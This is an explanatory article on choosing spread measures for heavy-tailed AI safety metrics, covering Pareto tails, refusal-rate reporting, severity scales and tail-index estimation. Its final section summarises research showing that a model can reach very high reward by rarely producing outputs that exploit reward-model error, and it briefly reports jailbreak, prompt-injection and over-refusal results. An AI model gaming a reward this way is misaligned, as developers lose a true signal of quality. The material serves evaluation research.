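# Reporting the spread of heavy-tailed AI safety metrics by mean absolute difference or standard deviation

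## Measures of spread and what a heavy tail does to them

An AI safety evaluation tests how often, or how badly, an AI model does harm. Evaluators give the model a set of prompts, or attack it on purpose (red-teaming), and score each output. The score may record only whether the model refused, or it may be a severity rating or a number from a reward model, a second network that grades outputs. Evaluators usually report the mean score, often with a standard deviation to show how widely the individual scores vary. The mean absolute difference also measures this spread, as the average gap between two scores picked at random. The choice between the two measures matters mainly when a metric occasionally produces an enormous score, because the true standard deviation may then be infinite even though the true mean absolute difference is finite.

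Suppose two laboratories test the same model, using prompts from the same source and the same severity scale, which has no upper limit. One scores 200 outputs and reports a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 4.4. The other scores 20,000 outputs and reports a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 10.7. The means are close, but the second standard deviation is more than twice the first. Both laboratories may have calculated correctly, even though a reader would probably conclude that one had made a mistake. If the scores have a heavy enough tail, their distribution has no finite standard deviation, so a hundred times more data does not give a better estimate of it.

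Many safety metrics cannot have a heavy tail because their scores are bounded. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 use pass/fail proportions as their main or only metric, while only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Heavy tails are a concern for metrics that grade harm or reward on a scale. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues, without measuring any tails, that an excellent average can conceal rare, severe failures, and that evaluators should summarise the tail when a loss is long-tailed.

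Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven language models and had three models, two of them among the eleven, judge the harm in each response. They summarised each model by its mean risk, its standard deviation (which they call volatility) and its average risk over the worst 5% of prompts. For the safest model, the mean was 0.158 and the worst-5% average was 1.689, so about half of its total risk came from 5% of the prompts. They call such distributions heavy-tailed. Whether a tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite is a separate question that requires some definitions to answer.

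### Four measures that are easy to confuse

X is the score of one output drawn at random, X′ is the score of another drawn independently, and E is the average over all possible draws. The definitions of σ, g and the mean absolute deviation below follow *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014), which compares the three statistically.

- The **standard deviation**, σ, is the square root of E(X − EX)², the average squared distance from the mean. The sample value, s, uses the sample mean and divides the sum of squares by n − 1.
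- The **mean absolute difference**, g, is E|X − X′|. Statisticians also call it Gini's mean difference. Some papers give the name to half this quantity, and a reader has to double their figures before comparing them.
- The **mean absolute deviation** is E|X − m|, the average distance from a centre m. Some authors take m to be the mean; Gerstenberger and Vogel take the median.
- The **median absolute deviation** is the median distance from the median. Half of the scores lie within that distance of the median.

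The last two share the abbreviation MAD. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a book on probability under extreme events, MAD stands for the mean absolute deviation. In Gerstenberger and Vogel's paper, it stands for the median absolute deviation. The difference matters here because the mean absolute deviation is infinite whenever the mean is, while the median absolute deviation is finite for every distribution. MAD could also stand for the mean absolute difference, which is a good reason to write g instead.

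Different measures of spread can give very different values for the same data. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* has an example with five daily temperature changes: −23, 7, −3, 20 and −1. They have a standard deviation of 15.7, a mean absolute deviation from the mean of 10.8, a mean absolute difference of 19.2 and a median absolute deviation of 8. All four values are correct. The measures differ even for normal data, where the mean absolute difference is about 1.13 times the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation is about 0.80 times the standard deviation, so a reported spread is of little use unless the measure is named.

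Even professionals confuse the standard deviation with the mean absolute deviation. The same book describes how its author and Dan Goldstein told investment professionals and graduate students in financial engineering that a stock moves by 1% a day on average, in absolute value, and asked them for the standard deviation of its daily returns, assuming a normal distribution. Almost everyone answered 1%, which is the mean absolute deviation. The standard deviation is about 1.25%. Readers of a safety table may well make the same mistake and take the printed σ for the average distance of an output from the mean. This overstates the distance by about a quarter when the data are normal, and can overstate it by far more when the tail is heavy.

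### Spread and standard error

Unlike the four measures of spread, which describe how much individual scores differ, the standard error of a mean describes how uncertain the mean is. The University of Edinburgh's *Error bars*, a page of machine-learning course notes, derives it from the variance of a sum. If n scores are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard error is the square root of this, σ/√n, and evaluators estimate it by s/√n.

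Collecting more outputs shrinks the standard error but not the standard deviation. For a well-behaved metric with σ = 4, the standard error is 0.4 with 100 outputs and 0.04 with 10,000. The standard deviation stays near 4 in both cases, because a larger sample does not make the model's behaviour more uniform. The two laboratories therefore cannot have printed standard errors by mistake, since the larger study would then have shown the smaller figure (0.08 against 0.31).

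It is easy to mistake a standard error for a standard deviation, because papers print both after a ± sign. *MoMHa* (2026), a paper on tuning the software around language models for accuracy and safety, reports standard errors this way, while *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports standard deviations. Both papers state which they use, in response to a checklist that requires authors to make this clear for error bars. The second paper also specifies that its standard deviations are across random seeds, meaning repeated training runs. The spread across seeds can be tiny even when the spread across one model's outputs is very large, so the label "standard deviation" is incomplete without the source of variation.

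Official guidance in the United States concentrates on the standard error, which for a benchmark's simple average is the standard deviation divided by √n. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. In a separate draft, according to the trade outlet Executive Gov, the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors. These show how precisely the test estimated the mean, but the table also needs a measure of spread to indicate how bad an unusually bad output might be.

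Any problem with σ also affects the standard error. The Edinburgh derivation assumes that the variance is finite, and according to the notes, students with an unbounded loss should ask whether it is.

### Both measures as averages over pairs

The definitions of σ and g look unlike each other, since one refers to the mean and the other to pairs of scores. Rewriting σ removes the difference. Expand the squared gap between two independent scores:

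E(X − X′)² = E(X²) − 2(EX)(EX′) + E(X′²) = 2[E(X²) − (EX)²] = 2σ².

Hence

σ² = ½ E(X − X′)² and g = E|X − X′|.

*When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (Mohammed, 2026), a paper on pricing insurance risks, bases its comparison of the two measures on this pair of formulas. Both start from the same list of gaps. The average gap is g. To get σ, we square the gaps, average the squares, halve the result and take the square root. The five temperature changes form ten pairs. Their gaps average 19.2, which is g. Their squared gaps average 494, half of that is 247, and the square root of 247 is 15.7, the same σ as before.

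Squaring weights each gap by its own size. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives an extreme example in which a million observations all equal −1 except for one of 1,000,000. The standard deviation is about 1,000, while the mean absolute deviation and the mean absolute difference, g, are both about 2. The single large observation produces almost all of the standard deviation. It also produces all of g, since the gaps between the other observations are zero, but g uses the size of each gap, while squaring multiplies each large gap by about a million.

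Mohammed states that g is finite if and only if the metric X has a finite mean (E|X| < ∞). The proof uses only the triangle inequality.

Start with a finite mean. The gap between two scores is never more than the sum of their distances from zero:

|X − X′| ≤ |X| + |X′|.

Taking averages on both sides gives g ≤ 2E|X|, so g is finite.

For the other direction, suppose that the mean absolute difference g is finite. It is the average of E|X − c| over all the values c that the second score can take. This average would be infinite if E|X − c| were infinite for every c, so E|X − c| is finite for at least one c. Since |X| ≤ |X − c| + |c|, E|X| is finite too.

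The same two steps work for squares, with (X − X′)² ≤ 2X² + 2X′² in place of the triangle inequality, and show that σ is finite exactly when the second moment, E(X²), is finite. A finite second moment guarantees a finite mean, because |X| is never more than 1 + X², but a finite mean does not guarantee a finite second moment. So a metric can have a finite g and an infinite σ, but not the reverse. Like g, the mean absolute deviation does not need a finite second moment, which *On the asymptotic distribution of the mean absolute deviation about the mean* (2014) lists as an argument in its favour.

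### The tail index and the Pareto distribution

A heavy tail is usually defined as one that falls more slowly than any exponential. A distribution with such a tail can still have a finite variance. The lognormal distribution, for example, is heavy-tailed by this definition, but all its moments are finite. Infinite moments appear with power-law tails, in which the chance of exceeding a large value x falls roughly as x to the power −α. The exponent α is called the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail.

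The Pareto distribution is the simplest example. With a minimum of 1 it has

P(X > x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1.

Doubling the threshold divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^α, however high the threshold already is. The chance falls to an eighth at α = 3, but only to about a third at α = 1.5.

When α = 1.5, the mean is finite but the second moment is infinite. Each time the scores grow tenfold, their probability shrinks by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. Their contribution to the mean is size times probability, so it falls to about a third (10/32) with each step, and the contributions add up to a finite total. Their contribution to the second moment is size squared times probability, so it roughly triples (100/32) with each step, and the total has no limit. In general, the contributions to the mean shrink when α is above 1, and those to the second moment shrink when α is above 2. At exactly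 1 or 2, the corresponding contributions stay constant from one step to the next, so their total is still infinite.

*On the asymptotic distribution of the mean absolute deviation about the mean* gives the result for any distribution whose tails follow a power law with α between 1 and 2, so the whole distribution need not be Pareto. Such distributions have a finite mean and an infinite second moment, and the paper's examples include Student's t and the Fréchet distribution. Only the far tail matters, and a sample contains the least information about that part of the distribution.

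A power-law tail can arise simply from mixing thin-tailed distributions. Mohammed derives one for insurance claims. Each policyholder's claims follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, but its rate varies across policyholders according to a gamma distribution. The pooled claims then follow a Pareto distribution that starts at zero. Severity scores could acquire a power-law tail in the same way if the prompts differed enough in how much harm they typically drew out, though whether any real set of prompts does so is an empirical question.

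For the Pareto distribution with minimum 1, exact formulas are available. The mean is α/(α − 1), as *Gini estimation under infinite variance* (2017) also has it. To find g, think of all the thresholds x that lie between two scores. The gap between the scores is the total length of those thresholds, and the chance that a given x separates the pair is 2F(x)S(x), where F(x) is the chance of a score at or below x and S(x) the chance of a score above it. Mohammed records the resulting formula, g = 2∫F(x)S(x)dx. For the Pareto distribution it gives

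g = 2∫₁^∞ (x^(−α) − x^(−2α)) dx = 2[1/(α − 1) − 1/(2α − 1)] = 2α/((α − 1)(2α − 1)), for α > 1.

The variance is the second moment, α/(α − 2), less the square of the mean:

σ² = α/((α − 1)²(α − 2)), for α > 2.

Mohammed's formulas for the pooled claims agree with both of these when his scale parameter equals 1. His curve starts at 0 and this one starts at 1, but shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the differences between scores.

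| Tail index α | Mean | Mean absolute difference g | Standard deviation σ | σ divided by g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1.49 | 1.79 |
| 2.1 | 1.91 | 1.19 | 4.17 | 3.49 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 3.0 | infinite | – |
| 1.1 | 11.0 | 18.3 | infinite | – |
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite | infinite | – |

The Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, provides an independent check on the row at 1.5. It equals g divided by twice the mean. *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) gives a Gini index of 0.5 for this distribution, which has a mean of 3, so g should be 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0.

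The standard deviation becomes very sensitive to the tail index before it becomes infinite. Between α = 2.5 and α = 2.1, the mean absolute difference rises by less than half, from 0.83 to 1.19, while the standard deviation nearly triples. As α approaches 2 from above, σ grows without limit and g approaches 4/3. The last column gives the ratio of σ to g. Mohammed proves that this ratio is at least 0.87 for any continuous distribution, with the minimum at the uniform distribution, and that it equals 1 for the exponential. The ratio has no upper limit. Two metrics with nearly the same tail index just above 2 can therefore have very different true standard deviations, and a report that ranks models by σ would then rank them mainly by a small difference in their tails.

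The mean absolute difference, g, also becomes infinite when the tail is heavy enough, at α = 1 rather than the standard deviation's α = 2. It grows as α falls towards 1, reaching 18.3 at α = 1.1. At α = 1 or below, the mean is infinite too, so there is no need to choose a spread to report with it. Even when g is finite it can be hard to estimate, and near α = 1 it is very hard.

### Infinite values and finite samples

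The standard deviation s computed from a sample of scores is always finite, whatever the distribution behind them, because the formula adds up finitely many finite numbers. The distribution itself can still have an infinite standard deviation, which means that the average of (X − EX)² over all possible outputs has no finite value, so s does not converge to a finite value as the sample grows. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* uses the word "undefined" instead, because the figure depends on the sample and does not replicate outside it. "Infinite" is accurate for a variance, since the integral grows without bound, but the practical point about replication is valid.

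The reported figure may still look stable. The same book plots the square root of the second moment for a series with infinite variance as observations accumulate. The line flattens as if it were converging, then jumps when the next extreme value arrives. A laboratory that stopped collecting data during the flat stretch would have an estimate that looked reliable.

This is enough to explain why the two laboratories' figures differ. Suppose their severity scores follow the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. The true mean is then 3 and the true standard deviation is infinite. Under such a tail, s tends to rise with sample size, so values of s such as 4.4 from 200 outputs and 10.7 from 20,000 are ordinary. If both laboratories had reported g, they would have been estimating the same number, 3.0, though either might still have missed it by a wide margin.

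## Refusal rates and capped severity scores, whose variance is always finite

The first thing to check about a metric is whether it has both a lowest and a highest possible score. Most safety metrics do, so their variance is finite whatever the model does, and infinite variance is no reason to replace σ with g.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Score a refusal as 1 and any other response as 0, and let p be the chance of a refusal. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so E(X²) = E(X) = p, and

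σ² = E(X²) − (EX)² = p − p², so σ = √(p(1 − p)).

Two independent outputs differ by 1 when exactly one of them is a refusal, and otherwise by 0. The first output alone is a refusal with probability p(1 − p), and so is the second, which gives

g = 2p(1 − p) = 2σ².

The relation also holds exactly in a sample, where g = 2s². Suppose k of n outputs are refusals. Of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, k(n − k) contain one refusal and one other response, so g = 2k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)). The squared distances from the sample mean add up to k(n − k)/n, and dividing by n − 1 gives s² = k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)), which is half of g. Reporting g therefore adds no information to s, and anyone who knows k and n can calculate both.

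Switching from the standard deviation σ to the mean absolute difference g can still mislead readers. At a refusal rate of p = 0.01, σ is 0.0995 and g is 0.0198, so if a laboratory reported σ one year and g the next, its model's refusals would seem to have become five times less variable. The ratio of g to σ is 2σ, which shrinks as refusals get rarer. The two measures are equal at p = 0.5, but g is fifty times smaller than σ at p = 0.0001.

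A report on a yes-or-no metric should instead give the count, the number of trials and an interval for the rate. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), which tested OpenAI models on altered versions of prompts, reports that GPT-4o refused 1,554 of 1,625. A reader can calculate from these counts that the rate is 95.6%, with a 95% interval of about 94.5% to 96.5% by Wilson's method, which works for rates near 0 or 1. The interval assumes independent trials, but these came in groups of 25 variants of the same base prompt. All the variants that got past the refusal came from 27.7% of the base prompts, so the report should also give the number of base prompts.

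A rate of zero is hard to interpret without the number of trials. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the share of harmless requests that each model wrongly refused. Without a system prompt, the figure is 0.59% (± 0.05%) for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.01% (± 0.01%) for Claude Fable 5 and 0%, with no margin given, for Claude Fable 5.1. The table doesn't give the number of prompts. If there were 300 independent prompts, zero refusals would be compatible with a true rate as high as 1%, but with 300,000 the rate could be only about 0.001%. The standard deviation (s) and mean absolute difference (g) would be zero in both cases.

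A confidence interval also leaves out disagreement about what counts as a success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same responses from two models under one attack, with 520 responses per model. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. The paper reports the number of responses and Wilson intervals, but only comparing the evaluators reveals this source of error.

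### Rates compared across prompts, hazards and models

A single refusal rate can describe quite different behaviour. One model might refuse every prompt half the time, and another might always refuse half of the prompts and never the rest. Pooled over all outputs, both have p = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and g = 0.5. If prompt i has its own refusal rate pᵢ and the average rate is p, the pooled variance splits into two parts:

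p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

The first part is the variation between repeated runs of one prompt, and the second is the variation between prompts. The total depends only on p, so it cannot show how much comes from each.

Repeated runs can show how much of the variation in refusals is between prompts and how much is between runs of the same prompt. *DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fallacious arguments, ran each of 1,200 combinations of claim and prompt five times per model. GPT-5.5 refused all five times in 48.4% of the combinations and never in 44.1%. If every combination had had a refusal rate of one half, only about 6% would have had either five refusals or none. Nearly all of the variation was therefore between combinations, which a report could show with a table of how many combinations had each number of refusals from 0 to 5.

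The rates lie between 0 and 1, so their variance across prompts, hazards or models is also finite. When they differ by large factors, the choice of scale matters more than the choice between σ and g. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the rate of unsafe responses to ordinary prompts ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content, a factor of 13. Under jailbreak attacks, which are meant to bypass a model's safeguards, the rates ranged from 14.78% to 22.66%, a factor of 1.5, so the gap between hazards narrowed in both percentage points and ratio.

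The two comparisons can disagree when events are rarer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. To measure very small probabilities, they sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighted the results. They also had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to make it a better attack. One query asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The table gives their estimates for three models and g across those models, calculated here first from the rates and then from their base-10 logarithms.

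| Wording | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | g of the rates | g of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00000093 | 0.00000013 | 0.00020 | 0.00013 | 2.1 |
| Most harmful rewording for each model | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The models' rates differ about 1,300 times more on the rewordings than on the original, but the logarithms of those rates differ eight times more on the original. The standard deviation shows the same reversal. Raw rates are useful for estimating how many harmful answers to expect from a given amount of traffic, while logarithms show by what factor the risk changes from one model or wording to another. g is easy to interpret on the logarithmic scale, where a value of 2.1 means that two models typically differ by a factor of about 130.

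Zero has no logarithm, though, and the logarithm of a rate can fall without limit as the rate nears zero, so finite variance is no longer guaranteed. Angell and colleagues left out queries whose brute-force estimate was zero and, when comparing methods, raised estimates below one in a million to that value. The same floor would cut the factor of 130 to about 34. A report that uses logarithms needs to state its floor and use enough trials per prompt to measure rates near it.

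### What a ceiling guarantees

Any score between a lowest value a and a highest value b has a standard deviation of at most half the range. The mean is the point from which the average squared distance is smallest, so measuring from the midpoint of the scale instead can only increase that average. No score is further than (b − a)/2 from the midpoint. Hence

σ ≤ (b − a)/2,

with equality when half of the scores are at each end. The limit is 0.5 for a judge that scores from 0 to 1, and 2 for ratings from 1 to 5. The mean absolute difference has the same limit, because in g = 2∫F(x)S(x)dx the product F(x)S(x) is never more than a quarter.

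If the mean μ is known, a tighter limit applies. The product (b − X)(X − a) is never negative, and its average is (b − μ)(μ − a) − σ², so σ² ≤ (b − μ)(μ − a). Readers can use this limit to check a published table. On a scale from 1 to 5, a mean of 1.2 allows a standard deviation of at most 0.87. The sample standard deviation s can be slightly higher, by up to 0.5% with 100 outputs, because it divides by n − 1 instead of n. A reported value of 1.5 must therefore be an error or some other quantity.

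### Severity scales in current use

Severity scales differ in their range and in what they grade. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) scores the worst behaviour anywhere in a conversation from 1 to 10, using a jailbreak rubric with Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic launched. In Petri, one model talks to the model under test and another judges the transcript. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) rates responses to harmful instructions from 1 to 5.

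Both rubrics mainly grade how far the model complied. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) instead grades the possible harm to the user. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades what an AI agent did with its tools, according to whether the action was reversible, reached other people or expanded someone's access. In a draft from mid-2026, Anthropic proposes a scale for the jailbreak technique. A technique's total is the sum of its scores for how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find.

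| Scale | Lowest score | Highest score | Largest possible σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri jailbreak rubric, 1–10 | Clear refusal | Concrete, actionable help (8–10) | 4.5 |
| Robotic health attendant, 1–5 | Clear refusal with an ethical reason | Full compliance that seriously violates medical ethics | 2 |
| *Safe for Whom?*, 1–7 | Essentially no harm | Death, permanent disability or complete financial ruin | 3 |
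| Owiredu-Ashley, L0–L6 | No harmful effect | A chain of harmful actions of rising severity | 3 |
| Anthropic's jailbreak scale, CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Informational | Critical | 2 |

Very different harms can share the top score. Under the Petri rubric, a complete guide to a petty fraud and a complete guide to a weapon could both get a 10, since both are concrete help. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) argues for reporting severity separately from compliance for this kind of reason. A severity scale has this problem too. In *Safe for Whom?*, one person's financial ruin scores 7, the maximum. The difference between two top scores is zero, so neither σ nor g reflects any difference in harm between those outputs.

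With a numerical score, the ceiling can even determine the standard deviation. Take the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 from the laboratories' example, and record every score above a cap as the cap itself. Integrating up to the cap gives exact values:

| Cap | Share of outputs at the cap | σ | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 10.7 | 2.9 |
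| None | – | infinite | 3.0 |

Every capped version has a finite σ, but its size depends mostly on where the evaluators set the cap. Raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 affects one output in a thousand and doubles σ, while g rises by about a tenth. Among bounded metrics, the case for g is strongest when a numerical score has a high cap and a long tail beneath it. A low cap distorts both measures, and with a cap of 10, g is little more than half its uncapped value. The cap makes the variance of the scores finite, but the variance of the underlying harm may still be infinite.

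### Ratings that only give an order

The Pareto example assumes that a score of 10 means twice as much harm as a score of 5. Most severity ratings are ordinal, so a higher rating is worse but the steps need not be equal. Anthropic intends each level of its jailbreak scale to be several times more serious than the one below. Suppose each level is five times as serious, and consider two sets of jailbreaks. The first is half level 1 and half level 3, and the second is half level 3 and half level 4. Calculated from the level numbers, σ and g are both 1 for the first set and both 0.5 for the second. If a level-1 jailbreak counts as 1 unit of harm, levels 3 and 4 count as 25 and 125, and both measures become 12 for the first set and 50 for the second. Under either measure, the first set has the larger spread in level numbers and the second has the larger spread in harm.

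A difference in means also doesn't show whether many scores changed slightly or a few changed a lot, which most readers would want to know. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared ways of filtering training data by their average score on a Petri scale from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Its own filtering method scored 0.12 lower than randomly discarding half of the data, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.25. That difference could come from 12 transcripts in every hundred falling from 2 to 1, or from fewer than two in every hundred falling from 8 to 1.

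Even the order of the scores is not entirely reliable, because judges disagree. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had three models score the same Petri transcripts and measured their agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.63 for harmful compliance to 0.75 for sycophancy. Owiredu-Ashley found higher agreement, 0.91, but all three judges in that study rated every true L6 chain as L4. A shared error like this removes the top of the distribution before anyone calculates the spread.

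For ordinal ratings, the number of outputs at each level is more useful than σ or g because it doesn't depend on the distances between levels. In Owiredu-Ashley's results, a defence that marks off untrusted text lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes at L5 or L6 rose from one to three, out of 50 in each condition. Counts this small could easily differ by chance, so they are weak evidence that the defence made the worst cases worse. But they show where to collect more data, which an average severity would have hidden.

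The counts also let readers apply their own cutoff. Wan and colleagues found that counting ratings of 3 or more on a 1–5 scale as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. With another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, the rate varied only from 5.6% to 6.2% across cutoffs, because most scores were near 0 or 10. If every score were exactly 0 or 10, the eleven-point scale would hold no more information than a yes-or-no outcome, and g would equal σ²/5, because the squared difference between any two scores would be ten times their absolute difference.

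## Testing reward scores and uncapped harm for infinite variance

A reward model usually returns a raw number with no fixed maximum, and an evaluation of an AI agent might count the money it lost or the records it exposed. Neither scale guarantees a finite variance, so evaluators have to examine the tail. The variance is infinite if the tail index α is below 2, and for a pure power law also at exactly 2. Only the largest scores are informative about α, so it is hard to tell whether the variance is finite.

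### A graph and a ratio

To estimate the survival function, P(X > x), from n scores, one can sort them from largest to smallest and plot the i-th largest at height i/n, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The height is the fraction of scores at least that large. Under a power law, log P(X > x) is a constant minus α log x, so the points follow a straight line with slope −α. If the line drops by less than a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in the score, α is below 2. Exponential and normal tails curve sharply downwards instead.

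A straight line on this graph is weak evidence, because a sample covers only a short stretch of the tail. For example, lognormal scores whose natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 2 have finite variance, but the slope of their survival curve stays shallower than −2 up to a score that only about one output in 12,000 exceeds. With a few thousand outputs, the variance would look infinite on the graph.

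Another quick check is to divide the largest squared distance from the mean by the sum of all the squared distances. As the sample grows, this share tends to zero if the variance is finite, but not if α is below 2. At α = 1.5, for example, the sum is on average only about four times the largest square in any large sample. Evaluators can put the outputs in random order, calculate the share for the first 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and see whether it falls. The fall can be slow even when the variance is finite. At α = 3, a thousand times more outputs divide the share by only about ten.

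### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator, named after the statistician Bruce Hill, turns the k largest scores into an estimate of ξ = 1/α. Write X₍₁₎ for the largest score, X₍₂₎ for the second largest and so on. Then

ξ̂ = (1/k) [ln(X₍₁₎/X₍ₖ₊₁₎) + ln(X₍₂₎/X₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + ln(X₍ₖ₎/X₍ₖ₊₁₎)], and α̂ = 1/ξ̂.

The formula works because a score above a threshold u in a Pareto tail exceeds u·e^t with probability e^(−αt), so the logarithm of the score's ratio to u is exponentially distributed with mean ξ = 1/α. The estimator averages k of these logarithms. An exponential variable's standard deviation equals its mean, so the standard error of ξ̂ is about ξ/√k.

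Suppose the ninth largest score in a sample is 20 and the eight above it are 21, 23, 25, 27, 31, 37, 47 and 78. The natural logarithms of their ratios to 20 add up to 3.98. Dividing by 8 gives ξ̂ = 0.50, so α̂ = 2.0, which is on the boundary between finite and infinite variance.

Eight values are too few to determine whether the variance is finite. If the true α is 2, the standard error of ξ̂ is 0.5/√8 = 0.18, and 95% of estimates fall between about 0.15 and 0.85, or α between about 1.2 and 6.5. This range uses a normal approximation, which is crude with eight values. An exact calculation for a Pareto tail gives α between 1.1 and 4.6, which also includes both finite and infinite variances.

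The 95% interval around a typical estimate excludes 2 only if k is at least (3.92/(α − 2))². The last column below assumes that the tail is the top 5% of outputs.

| True α | Top scores needed (k) | Total outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 320 |
| 2.5 or 1.5 | 62 | 1,240 |
| 2.1 or 1.9 | 1,537 | about 31,000 |

These sample sizes are minimums, because the interval would still include 2 in about half of all samples that large. They also assume independent outputs, so 25 rewordings of one prompt don't count as 25 independent scores.

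*Best-of-Tails* (2026), a paper on choosing among several model responses, describes the tradeoff in setting k. A small k keeps the estimate within the far tail but makes it noisy, while a large k biases it by including scores from the body of the distribution, where the power law fails. The usual solution is to plot ξ̂ against k and look for a flat stretch. If there isn't one, the data don't support reporting an α.

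Another weakness of the Hill estimator for reward scores is that it needs positive numbers and depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to every score in the example above raises the estimate of α from 2.0 to 2.7, although σ and g stay the same. A reward model's zero is usually arbitrary, so two evaluators could get different estimates of α from the same outputs.

A generalised Pareto fit avoids this problem by using only the amounts by which scores exceed a threshold. It models the chance that an excess is larger than y as (1 + ξy/b)^(−1/ξ), where b sets the scale. However, it estimates ξ less precisely than the Hill estimator does. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of the fitted ξ as (1 + ξ)/√k for k scores above the threshold, which is three times the Hill estimator's at ξ = 0.5.

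### False alarms

Zhou's paper describes how unreliable such a fit can be with a small sample. In a pilot, a language model completed 2,000 prompts and a classifier rated the toxicity of each completion. Fitting the top 5%, or 100 scores, gave a ξ of 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.00. Adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to raise ξ to 0.97. The pilot fits all passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, but with 30,000 prompts the two estimates were 0.91 and 0.92, so the apparent effect of the noise almost disappeared.

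The larger sample did not correct the estimates either. The classifier returns a probability between 0 and 1, so its variance is finite. Yet the estimates of ξ across four models were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean an infinite variance and, at the upper end, an infinite mean. Zhou traced the error to scores piling up near 1. After a logit transform, log(p/(1 − p)), which removes the bounds at 0 and 1, the estimates for the top 1% were between −0.18 and 0.00. A value of ξ at or below zero rules out a power-law tail.

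Even on the new scale, the choice of threshold could make two models' tails appear to differ. Zhou compared pairs of models at five thresholds, and one pair appeared to have different tails at only one of them. The difference failed a stability check, which requires ξ to change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points. Zhou also requires at least 500 scores above the threshold before making any claim about a tail. Few safety evaluations have that many, since a 5% threshold would require 10,000 outputs.

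The definitions of "heavy-tailed" and "tail index" also need checking, because a metric described in these terms can still have finite variance. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, reports heavy-tailed error severities in 17 of 21 open-weight models, meaning that the distribution falls off more slowly than an exponential over a severity scale from 0 to 4. Wang notes that claims about the far tail are impossible on a bounded scale. An exponential was the best fit for the other four models, and a pure power law was not the best fit for any of the 21. *Best-of-Tails* estimates a power law for rewards r between 0 and 1 after transforming them to 1/(1 − r). The resulting index describes how closely the original rewards cluster near 1, and the variance of those rewards is finite whatever the index.

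### Reward scores

Developers train language models to earn high rewards, and usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at almost no penalty by very rarely producing outputs with enormous rewards, while its outputs become no more useful. The paper therefore measures the tails of reward models.

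The next tests covered two open reward models of the time. Starling 7B-alpha scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Hill estimate fluctuated at lower values but was about 0.20 at the higher values, so α was about 5. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic source of text. Those scores looked roughly normal and the Hill plot never settled, so there was no sign of a heavy tail. A smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B gave roughly normal scores on random tokens.

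Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would reward highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's ordinary text. The gain is modest for a deliberate attack, but they searched only a tiny fraction of possible sequences and could not rule out larger rewards.

An α of 5 means the variance is finite, but the reward model can still have the problem described in their theorem, which covers every tail heavier than exponential. In their simulations of picking the best of many candidates, true quality eventually fell when the errors were lognormal or followed Student's t distribution with three or five degrees of freedom, all of which have finite variance. Checking for finite variance can therefore help in choosing between σ and g, but it can't show that training is safe.

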